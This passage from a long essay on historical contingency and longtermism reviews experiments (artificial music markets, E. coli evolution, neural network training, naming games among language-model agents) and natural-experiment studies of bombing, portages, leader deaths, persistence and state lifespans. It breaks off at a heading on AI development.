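In the earlier example, a decade moves even odds to 90–10. Pairs copied at the start of that decade disagree 50 per cent of the time, and pairs copied at its end disagree 18 per cent of the time. This gives 1 − 0.18/0.5, or the same 64 per cent.

Measuring the effect of a single act takes many more runs, because you have to compare how often each outcome occurs with the act and without it. Detecting a change in the odds from 50 to 51 per cent takes about 20,000 runs with the act and 20,000 without it, and detecting a change of one in a million takes about 2 trillion of each. Reruns can therefore show when a system is sensitive and whether the effects of a large intervention last, but they can't rule out tiny shifts in probability that might still matter when the stakes are enormous.

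### Eight markets for the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran eight parallel histories of a small music market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to eight "worlds", where each person also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

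They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people who could see the download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing any counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. The ranked list made both effects stronger. Because the worlds offered the same songs to the same kind of people, no one could have predicted the winners in a particular world by studying the songs or the people, however thoroughly.

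Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. The best songs never failed badly and the worst never became big hits, but a song of middling quality could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

The experiment ended before anyone could see whether these differences would last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that they were already disappearing. He divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the songs' ranking by downloads in each half matched their ranking by quality. The table gives the average correlation across the eight worlds. The last column gives the correlation he would expect in the later half if people had ignored the download counts.

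| Experiment | Earlier half | Later half | If people ignored the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List ranked by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the remaining world, a song that did not do especially well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in the other 15.

Good songs recovered even when researchers misreported their popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the ranking partway through, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded one and dropped to the bottom of the list. This helped the weaker songs, but when van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs in which the swap had put the weaker song ahead, he found that the better song then gained ground in every pair. In both of the worlds he examined, the original leader got more downloads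 than the song that had replaced it among the second half of participants who arrived after the swap, although in one world the margin was only 75 to 74.

Whether an early lead lasts depends on how strongly people respond to it. Van de Rijt shows that a lead for the worse option can persist only if new people choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but 95 of the first 100 choose it. If the next person gives equal weight to their own taste and to A's share so far, they have a 55 per cent chance of choosing A, and A's share starts to fall.

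How fast it shrinks depends on the weight $w$ that people give to earlier choices. After $n$ choices, the expected gap between A's share and its natural 15 per cent is roughly proportional to

$$n^{-(1-w)}$$

With equal weights, A's share falls to about 23 per cent after 10,000 people have chosen. If people give 90 per cent of the weight to earlier choices, A still has about 65 per cent at that point, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the lead was permanent. In the Pólya urn, $w$ is 1 and the gap never shrinks.

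Van de Rijt also ran his own, longer experiment, with seven choices between pairs of pictures, song fragments or texts. He gave the less preferred option a false lead, and in every trial the preferred option eventually overtook it and stayed ahead.

His conclusion applies only where popularity doesn't make an option more useful or its rivals harder to get, and where nobody punishes people who choose differently. Languages, railway gauges and governments all fail at least one of these conditions. "Quality" here also means only what people prefer when they choose alone. The music markets returned to tastes the participants already had, so they are not evidence that societies return to good values after a bad start.

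### Twelve populations of bacteria

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, evolution would take a very different course. The biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of that experiment in 1988, founding twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. His laboratory moves each population into fresh broth every day and, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, takes samples every 500 generations. It freezes the samples so that researchers can revive bacteria from any stage of the experiment.

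All twelve populations adapted to the broth, with similar gains in fitness. The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the descendants of the first citrate users took over that population and then diversified. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 30 years.

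Twelve populations is a small sample. If all twelve had the same chance of success over that period, one success gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance of about 0.2 to 38 per cent.

The long wait has two possible explanations. Citrate use may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population. Or it may have needed a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain others. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different dates. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria from every date should evolve citrate use equally often, but if earlier mutations were needed, bacteria from later dates should evolve it more often.

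Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. They concluded that an enabling mutation had appeared by generation 20,000, more than 11,000 generations before the first citrate users appeared at about generation 31,500.

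For all that time, the enabling mutation had made this population more likely to evolve citrate use than it was at the start, though nobody watching it could have known. MacAskill similarly warns that a point of no return may come long before its effects are visible. Here, though, the outcome was still far from settled, because citrate use remained rare even with the mutation, and most of the later restarts never produced it.

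*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that later changes depend on earlier ones when a mutation is useful only in combination with others, but not when each mutation helps or harms by the same amount whatever other mutations are present. Inventions and institutions are also often useful only in combination. A patent office, for example, is of little use without courts.

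In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute how much the experiment shows about historical accidents. Their team had earlier selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within about 100 generations. The long wait in the experiment may therefore have been due more to the daily supply of glucose than to a rare sequence of mutations. The comparison between early and late samples still holds, because Blount and colleagues tested both under the same conditions. But an outcome that depends on accidents in one environment may be nearly certain in another.

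How much history seems to matter also depends on whether we compare genes or traits. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that viruses' history influenced which genetic changes they later acquired, but not the traits they ended up with.

### Neural networks that settle early

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in thousands of small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. Researchers can save the weights at any step and continue training from two exact copies, so they can run the copying test almost perfectly.

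Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with networks that classify images. They copied a network at some step and trained the two copies to the end on the same images in different random orders. To find out whether the copies had reached the same region of solutions, they blended the final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ in various proportions:

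$$\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If both copies are in the same region, every blend classifies images about as well as the copies do. If not, the blends make more errors, and the largest increase is called the barrier. For most networks copied at the very start, the worst blends did no better than random guessing. Frankle and colleagues treated a network as settled once the barrier between its copies was below 2 percentage points.

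| Network | Task | Share of training after which copies stayed together |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

These figures come from images the networks had not trained on. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 didn't settle at any step the researchers checked. To check whether late copies stayed together just because they had less time to separate, the researchers gave late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 as much further training as early ones. The results hardly changed.

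Frankle and colleagues let different chance events affect the copies for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed chance altogether. They gave both copies the same examples in the same order and changed one copy only once. Changing one of a ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 weights at the start of training sent the copies to different regions. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change about a tenth the size of the starting weights to separate the copies.

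Training steps often get smaller over time, which alone could make a network harder to disturb. But in this experiment the steps were still getting larger at the 0.5 per cent mark, so the network's own state must have changed.

Researchers have measured this early sensitive period directly, but it settles only a narrow part of the outcome. ResNet-20 networks that began from different random weights classified 91.7 per cent of test images correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. Copies in different regions still represent images differently, and combining their answers can give better accuracy than either has alone. But as with the logistic map, the sensitivity offers no obvious way to steer, because changes in any direction at the start of training separated the copies.

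Unlike in the logistic map, the gap between the copies did not grow exponentially. The length of the sensitive period depends partly on design. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose training steps grew more gradually at first. Combining the two did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

A settled network can become sensitive again when its task changes. Developers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on something new. Longer initial training usually made fine-tuning steadier for the image networks. With BERT, a language model, Kwok and colleagues found the opposite on two of the five tasks they tried, where copies of the longest-trained version separated most. Longer initial training could also make OLMo, a larger language model, less steady when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. A disturbance early in fine-tuning still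 mattered more than a late one.

### Conventions among language models

A group can settle on an arrangement even if no member is trying to create one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents, all run by the same language model. In every turn, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's instructions listed the results of its last five turns but did not mention that it belonged to a group. The researchers tried four models from 2023 and 2024.

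With every model, the groups came to agree on a single letter. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in about as many rounds. Across 20 to 40 runs with each model, different letters won, but some won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners varied from model to model. So the groups predictably formed a convention, but which letter they settled on was partly luck.

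Part of the tilt came from the interactions. When agents could choose only Q or M, those running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in the first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third turn the figure was about 56 per cent, because the agents responded to mixed results differently depending on the letter. M's lead grew over further turns until most groups settled on it. Testing a single agent's first turn would not have revealed this.

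Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always named the other letter to groups that had already agreed on one. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents. A convention can therefore look settled and still be unstable. But the added agents never switched letters, so this part of the experiment shows the effect of permanent pressure, not of one brief disturbance.

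Critics have argued that these results can't be told apart from data leakage, in which models reproduce a known result because their training data described similar games. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team agreed that the question needs more work. Leakage could explain why the groups reach agreement, but it less naturally explains why different models favour different letters or why the size of the minority needed varies so widely.

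### What carries over to civilisation

In the networks and the naming games, the results varied most where the rules rewarded several options equally. Training rewards accuracy, so accuracy hardly varied, but a network could reach it through many different solutions. The naming game rewards players for agreeing, whichever letter they choose. If civilisation works similarly, competition might produce much the same weapons and industries every time, while values could still turn out differently, as Baumann's framework allows.

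The bacteria show that a strong incentive is not enough when the first steps towards an innovation bring no benefit by themselves. Citrate was a large, untouched supply of food, and any population that evolved the ability to use it would have gained a great deal, yet eleven of the twelve failed to do so in 30 years. A determinist could fairly answer that 30 years is not long, or that human inventors, unlike mutations, can look ahead.

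The experiments also don't support a general rule that the earliest events matter most. The networks were most sensitive at the start, the odds for the bacteria improved thousands of generations into the experiment, and most early leads in the music markets were shrinking. How a system works determines when it is sensitive, so the case for a decisive period in human history has to rest on facts about that history.

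All these systems also had rules that the researchers chose and kept fixed. A network settles while its task stays the same, and a new task can unsettle it. New technologies keep changing what a society needs to succeed, so by analogy we would expect new sensitive periods to keep arising until the rules stopped changing. MacAskill predicts that they will stop, either at technological maturity or under a government strong enough to prevent further change, but none of these experiments provides evidence about whether this will happen.

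These systems also couldn't redesign themselves. The bacteria couldn't protect a useful gene from mutation, and the networks couldn't choose their next examples. People can do the equivalent of both, and they might use that ability to make an early arrangement permanent or to undo one that had seemed permanent. The experiments give no evidence about which is more likely.

Even the word "early" is hard to apply to history. Frankle and colleagues could say that a network settled after 3 per cent of its training because they had decided when training would end, but we don't know how long civilisation will last. The roughly 5,000 years since the first states appeared would be half the history of a civilisation that lasted 10,000 years, but 0.05 per cent of one that lasted ten million.

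Someone who could copy the world could make one set of copies from the year 1500 and another from soon after the arrival of AGI, give every copy different luck, and compare their governments and values in the year 10,000. The main views imply different results. MacAskill would expect the copies from 1500 to differ from one another much more than the later copies. Lenman would expect both sets to vary equally widely. A strict determinist would expect all the copies to be alike, even if someone killed a few rulers or destroyed a few cities in some of them.

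Historians can run only a rough version of this test. They look for cities, countries or regimes that were similar until a war, an assassination or an arbitrary border affected them differently, and check how long the difference lasted. These cases are never exact copies, and they keep trading with, copying and fighting one another. Salganik and colleagues prevented such contact by keeping their eight worlds separate.

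## What shocks, leaders and institutions left behind

A natural experiment is an event that affects some places but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how they were already developing. Researchers have studied bombing campaigns, obsolete trade routes and the sudden deaths of rulers as natural experiments.

### Bombed cities and villages

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. Most other cities escaped. The Americans spared Kyoto because they thought destroying it might strengthen Japanese resistance, and they bombed Nagasaki only because cloud hid their original target.

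In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities to see whether the bombed ones stayed smaller. Let $\rho$ be the share of the damage to a city's relative size that remains later. For each percentage point of growth a city lost to bombing, it should later gain $1-\rho$ points on the other cities. If city sizes followed a random walk, $\rho$ would be 1 and the bombed cities would never catch up. The table gives their estimates and the ranges their standard errors imply.

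| Date and method | Share of damage remaining | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | −5% | −24% to 14% |
| 1960, allowing for growth before the war | 24% | 6% to 43% |
| 1965, allowing for growth before the war | −3% | −35% to 29% |

A negative share means that bombed cities grew past their old relative size. The typical city had recovered within about 20 years, although the last range is wide enough that a quarter of the damage might have remained. Reconstruction grants explain little of this recovery, since they contributed less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960.

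Japan's bombed cities may have regained their populations simply because refugees went home. In cities with casualties, the dead made up only about 1 per cent of residents on average, so most of the missing people were still alive. Davis and Weinstein respond by pointing to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs immediately killed at least a fifth and about a twelfth of the population, respectively. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer. In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

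This is what the structural view predicts, and Japan's longer history supports it. The regions that were most densely populated in 725 mostly still were in 1998, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two years. But recovery doesn't prove that geography alone determines where cities stand. People still know where a city was after bombs destroy its buildings, and they may rebuild there because they expect everyone else to.

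Vietnam was a harsher test than Japan because it was much poorer. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts. About 70 per cent of the bombs and other munitions fell on a tenth of them, and only 11 of the 3,500 villages in Quang Tri province escaped bombing. Since commanders choose their targets, heavily bombed districts might have developed differently even without the bombing. Miguel and Roland therefore relied on each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border that foreign powers negotiated in 1954 and where the heaviest fighting was later centred.

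They found no lasting local harm to consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density by 2002, and no increase in poverty. In the early 1990s, consumption was still somewhat lower in the bombed districts, but it then grew faster there. The state invested more in these districts after the war, so part of the recovery may have been deliberate.

Later studies have less uniform findings. Smith reports in *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* that bombed cities recovered less well in East Germany than in West Germany, perhaps because central planning held back the rebuilding of homes. Bombing left lasting harm in northern Laos but not in the south. In Tokyo, Smith and two colleagues found slightly worse social and economic conditions in the most heavily burned neighbourhoods decades after the war. In Cambodia, bombs had often failed to explode in fertile soil, which left the best land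 too dangerous to farm even after the bombing ended. Lin (2020), who did the Cambodian research, considers it an open question when and how war causes long-run underdevelopment.

Comparisons within a country also miss any effect the war had on all its districts. Miguel and Roland note that income per person in 2005 was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia, although those countries differ in many other ways. JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of bombing has held back Laos as a whole. The war in Vietnam also settled which government would rule the south. That may be its most lasting political effect, but comparing districts can't detect it because they all ended up under the same government.

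### Towns that outlived their purpose

Before the railways, much of the trade in the American South went by river. Where rivers crossed the fall line, the boundary between the inland plateau and the coastal plain, rapids forced traders to unload their boats and carry the cargo overland. Towns grew up at these overland routes, called portages. Canals and railways made the portages useless during the nineteenth century, so if natural advantages determined where people live, the towns should have declined.

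Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found that the effects of early settlement at portages, where boats and cargo were carried around rapids, had not averaged out by 2000. They compared land within 15 miles of a portage with other land in the same river basins, controlling separately for being near a river and being near the fall line. In 2000, census tracts near portages were about three times as densely populated as the others, and counties near portages about two and a half times. When they repeated the comparison using false portages further inland on the same rivers, the differences were smaller and statistically insignificant. The Mississippi also crosses the fall line, but it carries too much water for rapids to form there, and the crossing has no city.

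The size of the original advantage also still matters. The Savannah River drains a large area above the fall line, and Augusta, at its falls, became a centre of the cotton trade. The neighbouring Ogeechee River drains a much smaller area above the line. Louisville, the town at its falls, was briefly the capital of Georgia but is now about a tenth of Augusta's size.

Bleakley and Lin prefer to explain why people stayed at portage sites by coordination. Firms and workers benefit from being near each other, and many sites would have served equally well, but the portages determined which one everybody chose. People may instead have stayed to use what earlier generations had built, in which case the effect could fade as the buildings wear out. But houses from before portage became obsolete make up a smaller share of housing at these sites than elsewhere in the sample, and homes there are no cheaper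 than in equally dense places. Bleakley and Lin found no other old investment that accounted for the pattern, though they can't rule one out.

Japan may look different because its terrain is more varied, leaving fewer good alternative sites. The shocks also differed, since Japan lost buildings but people still had reasons to live in each place, whereas the American cities remained after the original reason for their location had disappeared.

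The portages are good evidence that early effects don't always fade, since the towns have not declined relative to other places in the century or so since their advantage disappeared. But the portages determined where cities were built, and people would probably have built cities of some kind anyway. As in the experiments with language models, an accident determined which of several similar options everyone came to share.

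### Leaders who died by chance

Countries often change leaders because of a crisis or an election, so comparing growth under different leaders doesn't show whether the leaders caused the difference. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) looks at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. For each of the 57 deaths with enough data, it compares average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of death.

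Growth varies a lot from year to year even when the leader stays the same. Suppose its yearly standard deviation is $\sigma$ and each average covers $T$ years. If leaders made no difference, the change in average growth would have variance $2\sigma^2/T$. Jones and Olken found that the actual variance was $J = 1.312$ times as large. If a leader's quality tells us nothing about the successor's, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

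$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}} \approx 0.06\sqrt{\frac{0.312}{5}} \approx 0.015$$

That is 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which over ten years would make a country about 16 per cent richer. For autocrats the estimate was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain them. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but only 22 of the deaths occurred there, so they could have missed a moderate one.

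China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong, in the years with data, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. In some other countries, growth fell after a leader died. Across all 57 cases the average change was almost exactly zero, and neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. *Leader Value Added* points out that we can learn little from this result about any particular leader's contribution. Someone who knew only that a ruler was about to die could expect growth to change, but not predict in which direction.

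In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken used such near misses in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), which covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004. In 251 of these the attacker used the weapon, which the study counts as a serious attempt, and 59 attempts killed the leader. In a lecture on this study and a related one, Olken explains that both look for changes of leader that resemble a random experiment. Whether an attempt takes place depends on politics, but once someone has fired, a few centimetres may decide whether the leader dies.

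Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. The comparison alone can't show how much of the gap came from successful attacks opening up regimes and how much from surviving autocrats becoming more repressive. It also applies only to countries where someone tried to kill the leader.

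The studies contradict the strict determinist claim that leaders are interchangeable. They fit a milder structural view, in which individuals matter when few institutions or rivals constrain them. But their evidence covers only years or decades, and a change of government can affect a country for that long without changing its prospects over the next thousand years.

### Present differences with old causes

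Some economists have looked for much longer effects by comparing conditions today with events centuries ago. Nathan Nunn combined shipping records with documents listing the ethnic origins of enslaved people to estimate how many people traders took from each part of Africa between 1400 and 1900 (*The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, 2008). The countries that lost the most people relative to their size are on average the poorest today. Nunn also found that traders took more people from densely populated areas, which were probably among the more prosperous, so it seems unlikely that these countries are poorer today only because they were already poor then.

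In 2011 Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon suggested distrust as a possible mechanism. Members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the slave trade reported less trust in neighbours, relatives and local government. People often kidnapped or sold members of their own communities during the trade, so parents would have had good reason to teach their children distrust.

Melissa Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a system of forced labour that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. Only villages inside a fixed boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts close to either side of the boundary, along a stretch where the land and people had been similar. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25 per cent less than those outside, and stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among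 their children.

Dell also traced how the effects lasted. Colonial officials had discouraged large estates inside the boundary, which would have competed with the mines for workers. Powerful landowners outside it later obtained roads, which helped people sell their crops. Districts inside still have fewer roads and more subsistence farmers. The forced labour ended two centuries ago, but the difference in land ownership outlasted it and led to the differences in roads and farming.

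### Whether the old causes are real

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind could be coincidences. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, income and much else, so researchers who treat them as independent cases will be much too confident in their results.

Suppose a researcher studies 500 villages in 20 regions of 25 villages each. The historical event affected whole regions, and the unexplained parts of income in any two villages of the same region have a correlation $r$ of 0.3. With $m$ villages per region, the true variance of the estimated effect is

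$$1+(m-1)r = 1 + 24 \times 0.3 = 8.2$$

times the variance that the researcher would calculate by treating the villages as independent. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.9. A result that seems to lie four standard errors from zero, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 attempts, really lies only 1.4 away, which chance would produce about once in six.

Kelly tested more than two dozen published studies by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that was similar in neighbouring places. The noise often explained present conditions better than the historical variable did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020) he allowed for broad geographical trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

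Defenders of the research reply that these studies often have more support than a single correlation on a map. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, found that distance from the coast predicts trust in Africa, where it affected exposure to the slave trade, but found no such pattern elsewhere. Dell's comparison of close neighbours should also be less vulnerable to broad trends, though studies with apparently stronger designs did no better on average in Kelly's checks.

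The historian Gareth Austin has a different objection, to what he calls the "compression of history". A study that connects 1600 directly to today leaves out everything that could have changed the result along the way. Dell's work is more convincing on this point because she gives evidence for the intermediate steps. Kelly's criticism means the literature as a whole is a poor guide to how often effects last for centuries, but it doesn't show that the effects faded.

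### Thorstad's case for rapid diminution

The philosopher Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, uses this literature to argue that most of our actions do not have large, lasting effects on the future. He calls the pattern rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. For example, if an act's long-term effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is less than one in a million. Astronomically large effects then add almost nothing to the act's expected value.

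Thorstad's main evidence is the recovery of Japan and Vietnam from bombing. He reasons that if even destruction on that scale left no measurable economic difference between places half a century later, ordinary acts are unlikely to leave one. He accepts that a few effects may have persisted, including those of the slave trade. But he stresses that such findings are few and often disputed, and that most of the events also did enormous immediate harm or good. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so its later effects don't clearly outweigh its immediate ones.

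That last point matters for Thorstad's own question of whether long-term effects should usually decide what we do. It matters less for whether early events settle the long-run outcome, because an event can do terrible immediate harm and also set the course of later centuries.

The other two points give Thorstad only limited support. In a talk on the same argument, he conceded that showing lasting effects to be rare would require counting cases. Even a careful count would reveal little about very rare events. If one large shock in a thousand had permanent effects, a researcher who studied 50 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no such case, yet those rare shocks could still account for most of the long-run consequences of all shocks. Assuming a normal distribution rules this out, but the sizes of wars suggest that historical events sometimes follow distributions with much heavier tails.

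Thorstad makes an exception to rapid diminution for the Space Guard Survey, a group of American projects that found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. He calculates that the survey might have cost about $7 for each future life it could be expected to save, even on a low estimate of how many people will ever live. His conclusion is therefore close to Shiller's, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception.

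### How long states have lasted

The lifetimes of states give a more direct estimate of a disruption rate. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Samuel Arbesman (2011) examined 41 ancient empires. Their lifetimes averaged about 220 years and fitted an exponential distribution, which means that an old empire was as likely to collapse in the next year as a young one. That average implies a constant risk of collapse of about 0.45 per cent a year, or 37 per cent a century. At that rate, an empire would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about one chance in $5 \times 10^{19}$ of lasting ten thousand.

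Under Lindy's law, by contrast, a state's expected remaining life grows with its age. The table compares a state's chance of reaching twice its present age under Arbesman's constant risk and under the version of Lindy's law in which expected remaining life equals current age.

| Present age | Constant risk | Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 25% |
| 250 years | 32% | 25% |
| 500 years | 10% | 25% |
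| 1,000 years | 1% | 25% |

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, using data on hundreds of premodern states. They suggest that environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity may have made states more fragile. Their result differs from Arbesman's for young states, perhaps because they had many more cases and included smaller powers. Lock-in escape velocity requires states to become safer as they age, and neither study found this.

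Tarsney's donation to prevent extinction beats public health only up to a certain rate, and Arbesman's rate is also about 34 times that limit, even if people settle other stars. So a donor who hoped to improve the far future by founding an ordinary state would have little reason for optimism.

But some of what a state starts can outlast it. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, and hundreds of millions of people still speak languages descended from Latin. Christianity and Islam have outlived nearly all the states that first adopted them. A language or religion can have a far lower disruption rate than a government, because people in many countries keep passing it on and no single conquest can remove it. Even so, a religion may keep its name and scriptures while its followers' values change a great deal.

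### The abolition of slavery

Slavery is the most discussed case in questions about values. Most large agricultural societies practised it, and for most of history few people called for its complete abolition. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Legal slavery has since disappeared almost everywhere. If abolition could easily have never happened, an early event has shaped the moral values of the modern world.

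The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against slavery was far from inevitable. Many people in Britain disliked slavery long before they organised against it in the 1780s. Brown thinks the American Revolution turned that dislike into organised opposition. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and slavery made the accusation easy. After losing the colonies, Britons could oppose the slave trade to show that their country still stood for freedom. Brown suggests that without the war, slaveholders in North America and the Caribbean would have remained a powerful bloc within a single empire, and a movement might have come much later or failed.

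In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable, since slavery was still profitable when Britain acted against it. The British government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its yearly spending, and used its navy and diplomacy to press other countries to end their slave trades. MacAskill finds it plausible that a world with modern technology could have kept slavery legal.

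Those who doubt that abolition depended on one campaign give more weight to other forces. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition succeeded when the Caribbean plantations had lost their importance to British capitalism. Many later historians have rejected his claim that the plantations were in decline, but there were other pressures. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, both before the British campaign. Several attempts at about the same time suggest that no single one was essential, as with simultaneous inventions.

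These attempts were not independent, however. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic exchanged letters and pamphlets, and the same revolutionary ideas circulated in America, France and the Caribbean. Early success could also be reversed, as when France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. France abolished it again in 1848. Industrial technology doesn't rule out forced labour, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a huge scale in the twentieth century.

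Much of this dispute concerns the date of abolition, whereas MacAskill's conclusion depends on whether it would have happened at all. If the British campaign had failed and each later decade had a 5 per cent chance of producing a successful one, legal slavery would have had a 36 per cent chance of surviving for another two centuries. With a 20 per cent chance per decade, its chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 per cent. Brown's evidence shows how much the campaign of the 1780s owed to circumstances, but not which of these rates is closer to the truth. MacAskill's claim seems plausible, but too uncertain to count as an established example of a permanent moral change.

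### From centuries to much longer spans

An effect can look durable in historical data and still be short-lived on the scale longtermists care about. If the gap between two regions halves every 200 years, researchers would easily find it after two centuries, but only about a thousandth of it would be left after 2,000 years.

Studies can also miss lasting effects. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that, despite the rapid recovery they measured, city sizes could contain a small permanent component whose influence might take thousands of years to show. Forty years of census data would be too short a record to detect it.

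Direct evidence for very low disruption rates would require an enormous amount of history. If researchers watch a group of institutions for $N$ institution-years in total and none of them fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

per year, provided that all the institutions share one constant rate and fail independently. To show that the rate is below one in 7,400 years, Tarsney's threshold for a civilisation that settles other stars, they would need about 22,000 institution-years without a failure. That might mean 22 institutions that each lasted a thousand years. For his Earth-bound civilisation, they would need about 250 million. And the calculation says nothing about a future in which the rate itself changes, which is the possibility that MacAskill's argument depends on.

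The choice of which events to study also makes lasting effects look more common than they are. Researchers often start with a present-day difference and look for its cause in the past, so they rarely examine events that left no trace. If 20 out of 1,000 past events had lasting effects, and researchers published studies of all 20 but only 20 of the other 980, half of the published events would have lasting effects, although the true share was 2 per cent. Bleakley and Lin avoided part of this problem by including every place where a river crosses the fall line, whether or not a trading town had appeared there.

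Another bias hides lasting effects. Natural experiments need unaffected places for comparison, so they work best for local events such as a bombing raid or a labour boundary. The events most likely to settle a civilisation's long-run outcome would eventually affect everyone, leaving researchers no unaffected place to use as a comparison.

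## Whether AI development so far has turned on single decisions

AI development is unusually well documented. Companies release new models every few weeks and announce many of their decisions, and outside researchers test the models. This record can show how much single releases, inventions and decisions have mattered so far, although no one can observe how AI would have developed without them. It covers only the years before AGI and can't show what a decisive period would be like.

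### A steady rise with many leaders

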